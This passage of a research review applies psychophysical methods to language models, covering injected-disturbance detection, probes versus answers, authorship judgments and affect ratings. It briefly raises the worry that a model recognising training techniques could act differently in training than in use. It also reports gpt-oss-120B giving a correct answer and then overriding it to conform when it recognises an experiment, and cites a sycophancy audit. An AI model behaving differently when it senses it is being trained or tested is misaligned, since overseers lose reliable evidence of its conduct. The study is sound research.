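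The two tasks also define a usable range of disturbance strengths for each model. The lower limit is the last strength tested before accuracy at locating the disturbance first moves away from chance. The upper limit is the last strength before accuracy on the comprehension questions drops below 95 percent.

| Model | Dropout rate p | Noise σ |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B | .14 to .68 | .006 to .014 |
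| Llama3.1-8B | .06 to .46 | .003 to .010 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | .10 to .52 | .001 to .004 |
| Olmo3.1-32B | .26 to .66 | .02 to .08 |
| Qwen3-14B | .10 to .46 | .05 to .10 |
| Qwen3-32B | .18 to .54 | .10 to .22 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | .012 to .52 | .009 to .04 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | .36 to .86 | .14 to .27 |

The lower limits mark the end of the range in which the disturbance makes no measurable difference to the choice. A threshold defined as 75 percent correct would be somewhat higher. In Seed-OSS-36B, dropout could remove about a third of the activations at every layer without affecting the choice. Flat stretches like this fit the idea of stable regions, although nobody has tested whether the two have the same cause. The noise limits are hard to compare between models, because the same σ is a larger disturbance in a model with smaller activations. For Olmo, the table uses only the model's preference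 between the two sentences, because the model answered "neither" at low strengths.

A disturbed sentence might also stand out because its words seem improbable to the model. But Fornasiere and colleagues found that, in most models, disturbing the second sentence made its words more probable. The model may still register the disturbance as a problem with the text rather than with its own processing, a possibility the comprehension questions do not address. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues cite work by Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel in which models that seemed to detect injections could not reliably distinguish them from matched changes to the input.

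### One sentence at a time

Fornasiere and colleagues next showed the models a single sentence and asked whether a disturbance had been applied. With no disturbance, no model answered "yes" more than 12.6 percent of the time. With the strongest disturbances, most models answered "yes" in at least 66 percent of trials with dropout and 96 percent with noise. Even a model with the highest false-alarm rate and the lowest of these hit rates would have a d′ of about 1.6 for dropout and 2.9 for noise.

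In five models, the share of "yes" answers followed an S-shaped curve, much like a psychometric function for a faint light. Llama, Olmo and Gemma did worse, even though they could locate a disturbance. Some drop in accuracy is expected, because two sentences provide more evidence than one. An unbiased observer with a d′ of 2 is right 84 percent of the time on single sentences and 92 percent when choosing between two. Reluctance to say "yes" can also lower accuracy on single sentences without affecting the choice between two.

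To test for a general bias towards "yes", the researchers asked 12 other questions about the disturbed sentences. On questions whose answer was clearly no, such as whether an English sentence was in French, no model said "yes" more than 17.1 percent of the time, and only Qwen3-32B and Olmo exceeded 6.4 percent. Four questions, such as whether a coin tossed earlier had landed on heads, had no knowable answer, so the model had no firm answer that could hide a bias.

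Some models could distinguish between the two disturbances. Qwen3-32B was strongly biased toward answering "dropout". At the highest strength, it identified 99 percent of dropout trials correctly but only 14.5 percent of noise trials, for an average accuracy of 57 percent. Its d′ had nevertheless risen from about zero at the lowest strength to 1.3. When the researchers called the options "masking" and "jitter", the bias nearly disappeared and the model identified 87 percent of noise trials correctly. Qwen3.8-27B also improved as the disturbance grew stronger, but the other six models did not improve consistently. None of 50 unrelated pairs of labels, such as "vanilla" and "chocolate", produced the same pattern in the two Qwen models.

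A probe could easily distinguish dropout from noise. It is unclear how a model connects the difference with the right words, since the developers' documentation does not mention using either disturbance to train these models. Fornasiere and colleagues worry that a model able to recognise training techniques could behave differently during training than in ordinary use.

### Do size and training explain the disagreement?

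In the clearest failure, injection raised "yes" answers to unrelated questions as much as to the question about injection. That model had 8 billion parameters, while most of the positive results come from models with 27 billion or more. Hahami and colleagues also found that larger models were generally better at locating an injection. At the best settings, their 1-billion-parameter Llama scored at or below chance, the 3-billion version about 65 percent and the 8-billion version about 88 percent. Training the smallest model on the task raised its average accuracy across all settings from 10 to 61 percent, so small models can learn it.

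Size alone does not explain the results, however. Qwen3-VL-8B reported injections without saying "yes" more often to unrelated factual questions, and Qwen3-14B was among the five models with orderly yes/no curves, while the larger Gemma4-31B was not. Both studies of Llama-3.1-8B found that it can locate a disturbance but gives poor yes/no reports, which suggests that the form of the question accounts for part of the dispute.

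Training changes how models answer when asked whether they detect an injected thought. In Macar and colleagues' experiment, the base version of Gemma3-27B claimed to detect one about 40 percent of the time, whether or not there had been an injection. They also tested Olmo-3.1-32B after successive stages of post-training. After it was trained to imitate example dialogues, it reported an injection 11.5 percentage points less often when there was one than when there was not. After direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, it reported an injection 9.8 points more often when there was one, with almost no false alarms. Swapping the better and worse answers during training reversed the effect.

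Fornasiere and colleagues studied the same Olmo stages with dropout and noise and reached a different conclusion. The base model could already locate the disturbed sentence, although its yes/no answers were at chance. After imitation training, it said "yes" more often as the disturbance grew. DPO then made it say "yes" less often, both with and without a disturbance. DPO also lowered the rate of "yes" for questions with no knowable answer, such as the coin toss, but not for questions whose answer was clearly yes. It had therefore raised the criterion without lowering sensitivity. Because the change also affected questions like the coin toss, DPO had not specifically taught Olmo to deny unusual internal states.

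Both studies show that DPO reduces unwarranted claims, but their results differ on whether Olmo could report a disturbance before that stage. Noise may be easier to detect than a concept, or the difference may come from how responses were measured, since Macar and colleagues graded written answers while Fornasiere and colleagues recorded a choice between two options. Testing both kinds of disturbance at each stage of Olmo's training, with the same two-sentence task and the same yes/no question, would distinguish these explanations.

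## What do these methods find that ordinary tests miss?

A model can answer wrongly because it lacks the information, because its criterion is so extreme that the information hardly affects the answer, or because it has the information but uses it the wrong way. An accuracy score doesn't distinguish these causes. Dong and colleagues, who built the flipped-evidence test, give an example from a benchmark that tests when models call a software tool. Gemma-2-9B and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same balanced accuracy (.65 and .64). But Gemma rarely called the tool, while Phi called it in most cases, including many where it should not have, so training that encouraged tool calls would help Gemma and harm Phi.

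### Telling the causes apart

A probe tested on new items estimates whether a model's activations contain the information needed to answer. The model's graded preference, the difference between the log probabilities of its two possible answers, shows whether that information reaches the output. The AUC or d′ of this preference does not depend on the criterion. Because each cause has a different remedy, an intervention can then test the diagnosis. The table lists the results to expect when a model's written answers are poor.

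| Cause | Probe | Graded preference | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Near chance | Near chance | Neither a new threshold nor a new readout |
| Shifted criterion | Well above chance | Well above chance, but mostly on one side of the threshold | Moving the threshold |
| Misused information | Well above chance | Near or below chance | Changing the readout |

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) propose a similar scheme and report a clear case of a shifted criterion. They asked Qwen3-0.6B whether a conclusion followed from a list of premises. It answered "yes" to all 1,200 items, half of which were invalid, and so scored exactly 50 percent. But a probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of .96, and the model's graded preference separated them with an AUC of .89. Moving the threshold by a single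 number, fitted on other logical structures, raised accuracy to 81 percent. Part of the probe's success came from the plausibility of the conclusions, since a probe still reached an AUC of .82 when the model was not given the premises.

The same model probably lacked the information needed for a harder task, judging where an ant would end up after four to six moves on a grid. The AUC was .54 for the graded preference and .58 for the linear probe, where .5 is chance. The model may still have had the information in a more complex form that a linear probe can miss.

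Villuri and colleagues argue that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities. In Qwen3-8B, the probe's AUC on the logic task was only .008 higher than that of the graded preference. A probe that beats a model's written answers is therefore weak evidence that the model misuses information, unless the probe also beats the graded preference.

### Sensitivity below chance

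Laubrock's study of authorship judgments provides the best evidence that models misuse information they have. Its German texts were 300 short chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries, each written by a person or an AI. Probes distinguished the two kinds of author with a median d′ of 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the newspapers and 3.70 for the textbooks. The d′ for the models' own preferences was mostly near zero or negative. After post-training, Qwen3-8B had a d′ of −1.01 on the newspaper segments, and Gemma 3 12B had −0.81 on the chats.

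Laubrock calculated d′ from the AUC:

d′ = √2 · z(AUC)

A d′ of −1.01 corresponds to an AUC of about .24, which means that if we picked one AI text and one human text at random, Qwen would rate the AI text as more likely to be AI only about 24 percent of the time.

An AUC below .5 means the model tends to rate human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. Its ratings must therefore depend on properties that really differ between the two kinds of text, but in the wrong direction. A bias towards one answer cannot produce this result. Suppose the log odds of "AI" are +1 for a human text and −1 for an AI text. A bias towards "human" might lower both by 3, to −2 and −4, but the human text would still have the higher odds. Missing information cannot explain the result either, because it would make the order random and the AUC near .5.

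When Laubrock applied probes trained on the newspaper segments to the chats, they also got the order wrong in the Gemma and Qwen models, with a d′ of about −0.5. Some properties that are signs of AI writing in a newspaper are signs of human writing in a chat, so a model that used the same criteria for both could do well on the newspaper segments and badly on the chats. The reversal therefore doesn't mean that the model has a single representation of authorship and applies it in reverse.

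### The lens model

Laubrock used the psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model to find out which properties the answers followed. The lens model treats a judgment as a prediction from observable cues, such as word length, and is used to test whether the judge weights the cues according to how useful they actually are. Laubrock adds a second lens for language models. The language model first encodes the cues in its activations, and the readout then weights the encoded information to produce an answer.

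The lens model equation divides a judge's success into parts:

rₐ = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

The correlation between the answers and the truth is rₐ. Rₑ measures how well the cues predict the truth, and Rₛ measures how well they predict the answers. G is the correlation between the two sets of predictions, and C is any agreement the cues do not capture. If Rₑ is .5, Rₛ is .6 and G is −.5, the cues contribute −.15 to rₐ, and the judge would be using valid cues fairly consistently but in the wrong direction.

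With 34 properties of the chat messages as cues, G was between −.49 and −.61 for the post-trained Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models. The AI messages contained more verbs and adverbs and a more varied vocabulary than the students' messages, but these models generally treated long words, nouns, adjectives and hard-to-read text as signs of AI. Laubrock suggests that the models may have learned an outdated stereotype of formal AI writing, but he could not test this. OLMo 2 was an exception, with a G of +.37 after imitation training.

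*Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) reports a similar reversal in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B. Some directions that detected a concept in the activations steered the model away from that concept when added.

### What post-training changed

Post-training lowered the d′ of the answers by an average of 0.34 across the six model families (95 percent interval 0.11 to 0.56). d′ fell in 14 of 18 combinations of model and text type when the prompt was the same before and after post-training. The size of the change depended on the prompt's wording, and d′ fell with all three of Laubrock's prompts in only 8 of the 18 combinations. Many of the base models were already near or below chance, so post-training mostly worsened an existing weakness.

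In the base-rate test, post-training also changed five of the six models from underreacting to overreacting. Raising the stated share of AI texts from 20 to 80 percent multiplies the prior odds by 16, from 1/4 to 4, so an ideal observer would raise the log odds of "AI" by ln 16, or 2.77, for every text. The base models raised them by only 0.18 to 1.40, while the five overreacting post-trained models raised them by 3.67 to 10.93. Post-trained models gave more extreme log odds in general, which accounts for some of this. The wording also mattered, since naming the human share first cut Gemma 3 4B's shift from 10.65 to 5.61. Laubrock speculates that post-trained models treat the stated share partly as a hint about the expected answer.

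To find where in the network the drop in d′ arose, Laubrock used model stitching, which joins the lower layers of one version of a model to the upper layers of another. This can work without adjustment when both versions started from the same weights. He stitched together versions of OLMo 2 and, separately, versions of Apertus 1.5. The developers of both models had released a version from just after the first stage of post-training, in which a model learns to imitate example dialogues. On the textbook summaries, Apertus had a d′ of 0.43 before this stage and −0.04 after it. With the first 8 of its 32 layers from the base model and the rest from the version after this stage, d′ was 0.59. The reverse combination had a d′ of −0.50.

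The early layers affected the result much more than the upper layers, which suggests that training changed more than the last steps before the answer. But both hybrids' results fell outside the range between the two original models, so stitching the models together itself affects the results. In a control task about general facts, the hybrids stayed close to the originals, but the models judged those facts well above chance, and such judgments may be harder to disturb.

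Activation patching by position showed where in the prompt the change had its effect. At layer 16, swapping the activations at the text positions between the two versions of Apertus had almost no effect. Swapping the activations at the question and answer cue, which came after the text, raised the trained model's d′ from −0.04 to 0.41 and lowered the base model's from 0.43 to −0.42. OLMo 2 showed the same pattern. In the lower layers of Apertus, though, the activations at the text positions also carried part of the difference. Post-training therefore mainly changed how these models took up information from the text.

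### When post-training repairs the answer

The result was the opposite when the models judged negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes separated true from false statements perfectly in all six base models, but the answers of the Apertus base model had a d′ of −0.88 and those of the OLMo 2 base model only 0.80. After imitation training, d′ rose to 4.54 for Apertus, the highest value the test could measure, and to 3.36 for OLMo 2. The base versions of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 already judged the statements perfectly, and OLMo 3 did slightly worse after the training.

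A probe trained on statements without "not" put the negated statements in the wrong order in both Apertus and OLMo 2. This suggests that the base models may have tracked whether the city and country belonged together, regardless of the negation.

Training sometimes repaired how the model encoded the statement rather than how it read that encoding out. In OLMo 2, copying only the trained model's layer 12 activations for the statement into the base model transferred 82 percent of the improvement, so the base model's upper layers could evidently use the improved representation. In Apertus, most of the repair appeared at the positions after the statement.

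Other researchers cannot reproduce the authorship results in full because the newspaper texts are confidential, the textbook summaries are under copyright, and the students have not yet agreed to let their messages be published. The truth statements are public, and one script reruns the main analyses of the negated statements.

### Changing the readout with 2,000 examples

Laubrock found thousands of true-or-false questions in the imitation training data for OLMo 2 and Apertus, but no requests to judge whether a text was written by an AI. To test whether such examples matter, he trained the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, either alone or with about 2,000 added judgments. In the main conditions, these judgments were about who wrote news articles, and their labels were either correct or random.

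Training on correct labels raised d′ to 2.18 on the newspaper segments and 1.39 on the textbook summaries, while training on random labels left both near zero. On the chats, correct labels lowered d′ to −0.58, compared with −0.21 for random labels. Probes trained on the base model's activations for the texts worked almost as well on the trained models, so training apparently changed the readout much more than the representation of the texts.

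Laubrock then examined the chats one by one, using a probe trained on the base model's representations of news articles. The probe's scores correlated at .68 with the answers of the models trained on correct labels, compared with .32 and .43 for classifiers that used only words or short letter sequences from the same articles. The probe's correlation with the answers of the models trained on random labels was only .04. Training on correct labels seems to have taught the models to use information about news writing that the base model already represented, even where that information was misleading.

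The experiment does not explain the original decline. Training on the conversations alone left the answers close to the base model's, perhaps because Laubrock used only about 2 percent of the original conversations and a lighter form of training.

### Does the model use what a probe finds?

The main objection to this kind of diagnosis is that a probe may find information the model never uses. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) describes earlier work in which probes often learned even meaningless labels, and proposes removing a property from the activations to see whether the model's behaviour changes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still treats probe accuracy as only correlational evidence. For example, in his number experiments, Cacioli found the clearest logarithmic spacing in layers where shifting it had little specific effect.

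The objection applies to Laubrock's probes too. Simple classifiers based on word frequencies separated the texts about as well, so the probes may have detected only ordinary features of style preserved in the activations. Their success does not show that the models had formed a judgment about authorship.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested the objection directly. They split the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into features and removed some of those that a truth probe weighted most heavily. Removing features that also strongly influenced the model's output, according to a separate estimate, changed up to 27 percent of its true-or-false answers. Removing other features that the probe relied on changed 6 percent, and removing random ones changed 1 percent. Some difference was likely because the researchers had selected the first group partly for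 its estimated influence. When they chose the features on half the statements and tested them on the other half, the first two figures were closer, at 12 and 8.5 percent.

The gap between what probes read and what steering changes can persist throughout training. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) studied Pythia models of 160 million to 12 billion parameters at eight points in training. Probes read the target property almost perfectly from the earliest point, but steering along the probe's direction had no detectable effect in 43 of 48 combinations of model and training stage. A probe that succeeds so early may be reading something simple about the prompt. Steering in one direction at one layer could also miss information that the model uses in another form.

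In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the last layer recovered the correct answer on 74 percent of the trials where the model had chosen the wrong one. The researchers interpret this to mean that the model had the information but didn't use it, though it might have used the information and still given more weight to a competing answer.

Patching and stitching address part of the objection because they measure effects on the answer without relying on a probe, and so they support Laubrock's claim that post-training changed the readout. But they show where two versions of a model differ, not where the information about authorship is. By layer 16, the positions after the text already contain information from it, so exchanging their activations doesn't reveal which computation changed. The training study is better evidence that the models had usable information, because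 the trained models' answers followed a probe fitted before training. The "@@" illusion tests a proposed mechanism differently, by changing only the text.

### A comparison from vision

Activations can also explain why sensitivity changes. In *Using Artificial Neural Networks to Relate External Sensory Features to Internal Decisional Evidence*, Green, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked people which way a striped patch was tilted. With clear patches and tilts of 0.4 to 2.4 degrees, sensitivity (d′) rose linearly, by about 0.78 per degree. With faint, noisy patches and tilts of 7 to 42 degrees, it stopped rising beyond 14 degrees, although people were right only 69 to 79 percent of the time and so had room to improve.

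A higher d′ can mean that the average evidence for the two answers has moved further apart or that the evidence has become less noisy, and behaviour alone cannot show which has happened. Green and colleagues trained small image networks to judge tilt and found the same two patterns. In the networks' activations, larger tilts changed the distance between the averages but not the spread. The plateau arose because the averages stopped moving apart.

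The two experiments on people differed in contrast, noise and reference angle, so any of these could have contributed to the change in pattern. The networks showed both patterns at the same contrast and noise levels, which suggests that the range of tilts is enough to produce the change. However, the networks' d′ peaked at about 7 degrees rather than 14, and a similar curve does not show that the human brain works the same way.

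### What the methods cost

These measurements require many trials. Each of Green and colleagues' participants completed 1,080, and the networks received 58,000 images per task. Running a language model thousands of times is relatively inexpensive, but finding enough different stimuli can be hard. Laubrock's newspaper segments came from only 14 articles, so his margins of error for them are probably too narrow. Small samples also limit the highest d′ an experiment can measure. With 100 pairs of statements, the highest value Laubrock's method can give is 3.64, so it may miss slight damage to a perfect judgment.

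Measuring a threshold also requires stimuli that vary in known steps. Authorship has no natural scale like degrees of tilt, so Laubrock could measure sensitivity but not a threshold. An experimenter could create a scale by replacing a growing share of a human text with AI-written sentences, though equal increases in that share might not add equal evidence of AI authorship.

The most serious limit is access to the models. Tracing a change through post-training requires both a model's weights and its intermediate versions, and developers had released the intermediate versions for only three of Laubrock's six base models.

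Confidence ratings can partly explain why a commercial model misjudges messages. In a pilot, Laubrock asked four commercial models to judge the chat messages, and none called more than 16 percent of the AI messages AI. Claude Opus 4.6's ratings still ranked the messages largely in the right order (AUC .69 to .90, depending on the prompt), which suggests that it used a strict criterion for calling a message AI. GPT-5.4-mini's ratings ranked them in the wrong order (AUC .20 to .34), which no criterion can explain. If the ratings had been at chance, only the models' activations could have helped show whether the models lacked the information or had it but didn't use it.

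## Where does the comparison with human perception break down?

Psychologists designed most of these methods for people, so they could assume some facts about their volunteers without stating them. A volunteer has eyes, gets tired, responds differently from trial to trial and differs from other volunteers. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, warn that such assumptions may not hold for language models. Some clearly don't, though how much this matters depends on what the experimenter wants to conclude.

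### No sense organ

When a light gets brighter, more photons reach the retina, and the visual system has to respond to them. A text model receives no such physical signal. In an experiment on duration, it receives tokens such as "30 seconds", and the experimenter places them on a scale of time. The model may not use that scale. Qwen3-4B-Base, for instance, judged similar lengths mostly by the larger number or the larger unit, so a threshold in centimetres would describe the test items more than the model.

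One remedy is to let the model's own responses determine the stimuli. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives an example from image recognition. People can recognise a photograph from a small cropped patch, but their accuracy drops sharply once the patch shrinks below a critical size. Neural networks' accuracy seemed to decline gradually, but the networks were tested on patches selected in experiments on people. When Funke and colleagues selected patches by testing the networks instead, the networks' accuracy dropped sharply too. People and networks still differed in which patches they needed, but the sharp drop wasn't unique to human vision.

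An experimenter with access to the weights can also look for the model's own axis in its activations, as Anthropic's researchers did for line length.

### Variation between trials

Suppose a model says "yes" to a faint pattern whenever its contrast exceeds a threshold, and the threshold is .10, .12, .14, .16 or .18, depending on which of five wordings the question uses. With any one wording, the yes-rate jumps from 0 to 100 percent at the threshold. If the experimenter pools the answers across wordings, the yes-rate climbs in steps of 20 points and looks like the curve of a noisy observer. The slope of that curve then measures how much the threshold varies with wording.

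A prompt's wording can greatly affect a model's answers. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025) cites an experiment in which relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of GPT models' moral preferences. Fitting a separate curve for each wording, as Hernández-Cámara and colleagues did for contrast, avoids confusing this variation with noise.

Repeating the same prompt adds answers but little information. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 open models of 3 to 72 billion parameters for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up or calculate. In the typical model, 91 percent of the variance in error was common to all its answers to the same question. If ρ is this share, N answers are worth

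N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Thirty answers from one model were therefore worth about 1.1. Raising the temperature changed the error of the averaged answers by only about 1 percent at most.

The same formula applies when a study reuses its prompts. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of how readily Google's Gemini models tell users what they want to hear, collected 8,830 responses to 350 prompts. These responses carried about as much information as 1,716 independent ones, so the reported margins of error were less than half as wide as they should have been.

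The slope of a human psychometric function also combines several kinds of variation, including wandering attention and a shifting criterion. With a model, the experimenter can at least hold the wording, sampling and stimulus constant in turn and measure how much each contributes.

### An observer that has read the textbook

In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, several actors give the same obviously wrong answer about which line matches another. Volunteers go along with them about a third of the time. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) tested OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B on a text version. The model never went along when the prompt described a routine task, but did so 83 percent of the time when the prompt described a replication of Asch's experiment. It stated the correct answer before overriding it, so it had not misjudged the lines. Two Llama models almost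 never conformed under either description.

New content helps control for memorisation but doesn't rule out every influence of the training data. People tend to prefer a sure gain to a gamble, but will gamble to avoid a sure loss. Bose found that gpt-oss-120B showed almost no such framing effect unless the prompt named the effect. It was then larger for an invented scenario (.79) than for the textbook one (.62). The model can't have memorised the answer to the invented scenario, but it may have learned how framing experiments are supposed to turn out. Bose used only one scenario of each kind, so the difference between them is tentative.

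A humanlike answer to a famous stimulus is therefore weak evidence, as the illusion look-alikes also showed. But a model that has learned about an effect may still show it, just as people who know that the Müller-Lyer lines are equal still see one as longer. An experimenter needs a result that the model could not have produced from this knowledge. The "@@" illusion qualifies because nobody had described it when Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Haiku. A precise numerical prediction, such as how far the point of subjective equality will move when the arrowheads get shorter, is also much harder to recall than the name of an illusion.

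### Token positions instead of time

A person who has adapted to a stimulus recovers as time passes. An hour's pause between two prompts has no effect on a model unless the developer updates it in the meantime. Ten thousand prompts in separate conversations don't cause fatigue either, because the model's weights stay the same. The fall in the repeated-word curve therefore cannot be fatigue in the usual sense, and researchers testing for recovery have to add text instead of waiting.

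For many experiments this is an advantage. Every trial can begin from exactly the same state, which no one can arrange with a person.

Viewing time has a closer counterpart in the amount of computation a model does before answering. Millière and Rathkopf describe Huginn-0125, an experimental model that can refine its activations over a variable number of rounds. In one test, it had to complete a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars "because the ____ were too big". It favoured "jars" after a few rounds and "glow sticks" after more. Researchers could plot accuracy against the number of rounds, much as they plot human accuracy against viewing time, although the model's input remains available throughout.

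### Several models are not several people

An effect that appears in five of five models is weaker evidence than one that appears in five of five people, because the models' answers are less independent. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's data, the errors of different models correlated at .59. By their formula, one answer from each of five models counts as about 1.5 independent answers.

The problem also appears in larger models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions correlated at .74 to .82. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models tend to have more strongly correlated errors, even when they come from different companies. Overlapping training data is a plausible cause, but features of the questions could also lead every model to the same mistake.

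Repeated runs of one model are even less like a population. Bose tried to reproduce the false-consensus effect, in which people overestimate how many others share their preferences. The runs agreed with one another so often that the model underestimated their agreement, which is the reverse of the human error. Bose attributes this to the sampling, not to the model's reasoning about consensus.

*Benchmark Illusion* (2026) describes widespread disagreement even among frontier models, which suggests that they may have distinct biases. Models can differ in this way even when their errors are strongly correlated.

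Psychophysicists often test a few people thoroughly, treating each person almost as a separate experiment. The same approach works for showing that a particular model has a mechanism. To learn what produces the mechanism, it helps more to compare models that differ in one known respect, as Paape did with Pythia models of different sizes, than to test five more commercial models.

### The same curve from different causes

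In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) criticise claims that image-recognition networks work like human vision. They point out that a digital clock can predict a mechanical clock perfectly despite having a different mechanism. Much of the evidence for the claims came from benchmarks that average a network's predictions over pictures differing in many ways at once, so a high score does not show which features the network used. Bowers and colleagues prefer experiments that change one feature at a time and that a wrong model would probably fail.

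*Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) describes a network that classified figures as well as people did until the experimenters swapped the positions of the parts, for example by moving the upper part below the lower one. People then changed their classifications, but the network did not. It had learned to classify figures by which parts were present, regardless of how they were arranged.

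Defenders of these networks disagree more about how to fix such failures than about whether they exist. *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (Linsley and Serre, 2023) argues for better data and learning algorithms. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) value the networks because their large capacity lets researchers study the broad structure of cognition as well as individual psychological findings.

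Both replies concern networks as models of people. Someone who wants to understand the network itself can study it without caring whether it works like a person. But a performance curve that matches the human one still doesn't reveal how the network works. For example, a model that compares numbers more accurately when the ratio between them is larger could be using a scale of size or comparing first digits.

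### Performance and competence

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a model lacks an ability because it fails a task designed for people. Firestone borrows a distinction from linguistics between competence (what a system knows) and performance (what it does). For example, infants know something about gravity, since they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface, but they still drop their toys because they have poor motor control.

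A fairer test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees cannot produce English speech sounds, so researchers tried to teach sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but not the grammar, which made it more likely that he lacked the ability to learn grammar, not just the vocal tract for speech.

Firestone suggests giving machines human limitations, giving people machine limitations, or adapting the task to each. For example, some networks that have to choose from a fixed list of labels confidently label patterns of noise as familiar objects. This seems bizarre to people, but when Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels too, people's choices matched the networks' more often than chance would predict.

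Millière and Rathkopf apply the distinction between competence and performance to language models. They define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, so the term does not presuppose humanlike knowledge. Researchers commit what they call auxiliary oversight when they conclude from a failure that a model lacks the ability being tested, and overlook an unrelated obstacle. Hu and Frank, for instance, asked models whether "Every child has studied" was better English than "Every child have studied". The models often did better when the researchers compared the probabilities they assigned to the two sentences. Mechanistic chauvinism is the assumption that a method doesn't count as a real ability unless people use it. A model that has learned a general algorithm for addition can add, even if people add differently.

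The comparison can also be unfair if it overestimates people. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls judging other minds against an exaggerated idea of human ability "anthropofabulation". *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives the example of expecting near-perfect grammar from a model while excusing people's mistakes. Most people misread depth-charge sentences, so a perfect score on them would be a poor standard for humanlike reading.

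One test that Lin reviews shows how both errors can arise. In faux pas stories, the reader has to infer that someone who made a hurtful remark didn't know it would hurt. Llama-2-70B outscored both people and GPT-4, but it tended to assume ignorance even when a story implied that the character knew. GPT-4 gave noncommittal answers when asked directly whether the character knew, but chose the right answer when asked which possibility was more likely. The original scores therefore overestimated Llama's ability and underestimated GPT-4's.

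The claim that a model has a hidden ability could excuse any failure, so it needs its own test. A researcher should name the obstacle, remove it and see whether performance improves. In Cacioli's duration task, that would mean giving both durations in the same unit. If performance doesn't improve, the case for a hidden ability weakens, as it did with Nim.

### How would it feel to win £10?

Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, applied these methods to reports of feelings. They described gambles with an even chance of winning or losing between £0.20 and £12, and asked models how a given win or loss would feel, from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). Each main experiment used 30 "participants" per model, which were separate runs of the model with different random seeds. The researchers fitted a curve to the ratings:

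v(x) = βx^ρ for gains, and v(x) = −β|x|^ρ for losses

β is the size of the rating at £1, and ρ is the curvature, like the exponent in Stevens's law. Gains and losses each had their own β and ρ. When every amount appeared in a separate prompt, ρ was between .01 and .37 in the nine post-trained models. Small sums therefore produced strong ratings, and larger ones added little. β was higher for gains than for losses in eight of the nine. People rate gains and losses about equally in this task, and usually give losses more weight when they make choices.

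The curve became much straighter when a model could compare amounts. The table shows this for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, with ratings calculated from the fitted curves.

| How the model rated wins | ρ | £1 win | £10 win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each in a separate prompt | .20 | 18 | 29 |
| One at a time, with earlier ratings in the prompt | .56 | 11 | 40 |
| All in one prompt | .96 | 5 | 42 |

GPT-5-nano showed the same progression, with ρ rising from .16 to .34 and then .98. The result also held for both models when the outcomes were changes in a stock price. Marks and Vollberg suggest that a model spreads its ratings across the scale when other amounts are in its context. The answer format also changed when all the amounts were in one prompt, but it stayed the same in the middle condition, where the curve had already begun to straighten.

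People also judge amounts differently when they can compare them, so this dependence on context does not distinguish the ratings from human ones. But it does mean that Kimi has no single valuation of £10 that holds regardless of the question.

Marks and Vollberg write that the ratings "are not evidence that models feel". A spreadsheet with the formula 18.4x^0.20 would produce the same smooth curve for Kimi's isolated ratings of wins. A model could learn such a relationship from what people write about money, and the stronger ratings for gains may arise because positive words are more common than negative ones. Llama-3.1-405B, a base model, gave similar ratings in an earlier version of the experiment, so post-training is probably not the only cause. The models' ratings also did not reliably explain their choices better than the amounts of money did.

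Lin cites a stricter requirement, that a score measures an attribute only if the attribute exists in the system and changes in it cause changes in the score. Marks and Vollberg could vary the money, but nobody has an independent way to vary a model's feelings or to establish that it has any. Fechner's experiments did not prove that his volunteers had sensations, but he could assume they did because they were human. Whether a language model has sensations is in dispute. *Machine individuality* (2026) includes a prompt asking a model to rate, from 0 to 5, how far it experiences a concept "through sight". A text-only model can answer with a number whether or not it experiences anything.

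The ratings do not show that models feel nothing, either. *Quantifying AI Psychology* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) argues that testing models for emotional variability is not meaningful because emotions come from biological mechanisms that models lack. That argument depends on a theory of what emotions require, which a rating curve cannot test.

### When is the vocabulary of perception appropriate?

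Terms such as "threshold", "d′" and "Weber fraction" are not misleading when they name a calculation. A d′ of 1 means the same separation between signal and noise for a person, a smoke detector or a language model. Using these terms does not imply that the observer experiences the signal.

Perceptual terms become useful when they lead to testable predictions. Calling a shift in a model's answers "adaptation", for example, suggests testing whether it wears off. Cacioli argues that psychophysics can help describe how a model represents any continuous quantity, such as probability or reward, and can test whether the model's activations are orderly separately from whether its judgments are good. Lin recommends defining computational counterparts of psychological terms. "Introspection" could mean a model's ability to monitor and accurately report its own activations. Researchers can use the injection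 experiments to test that ability without deciding whether the model is self-aware.

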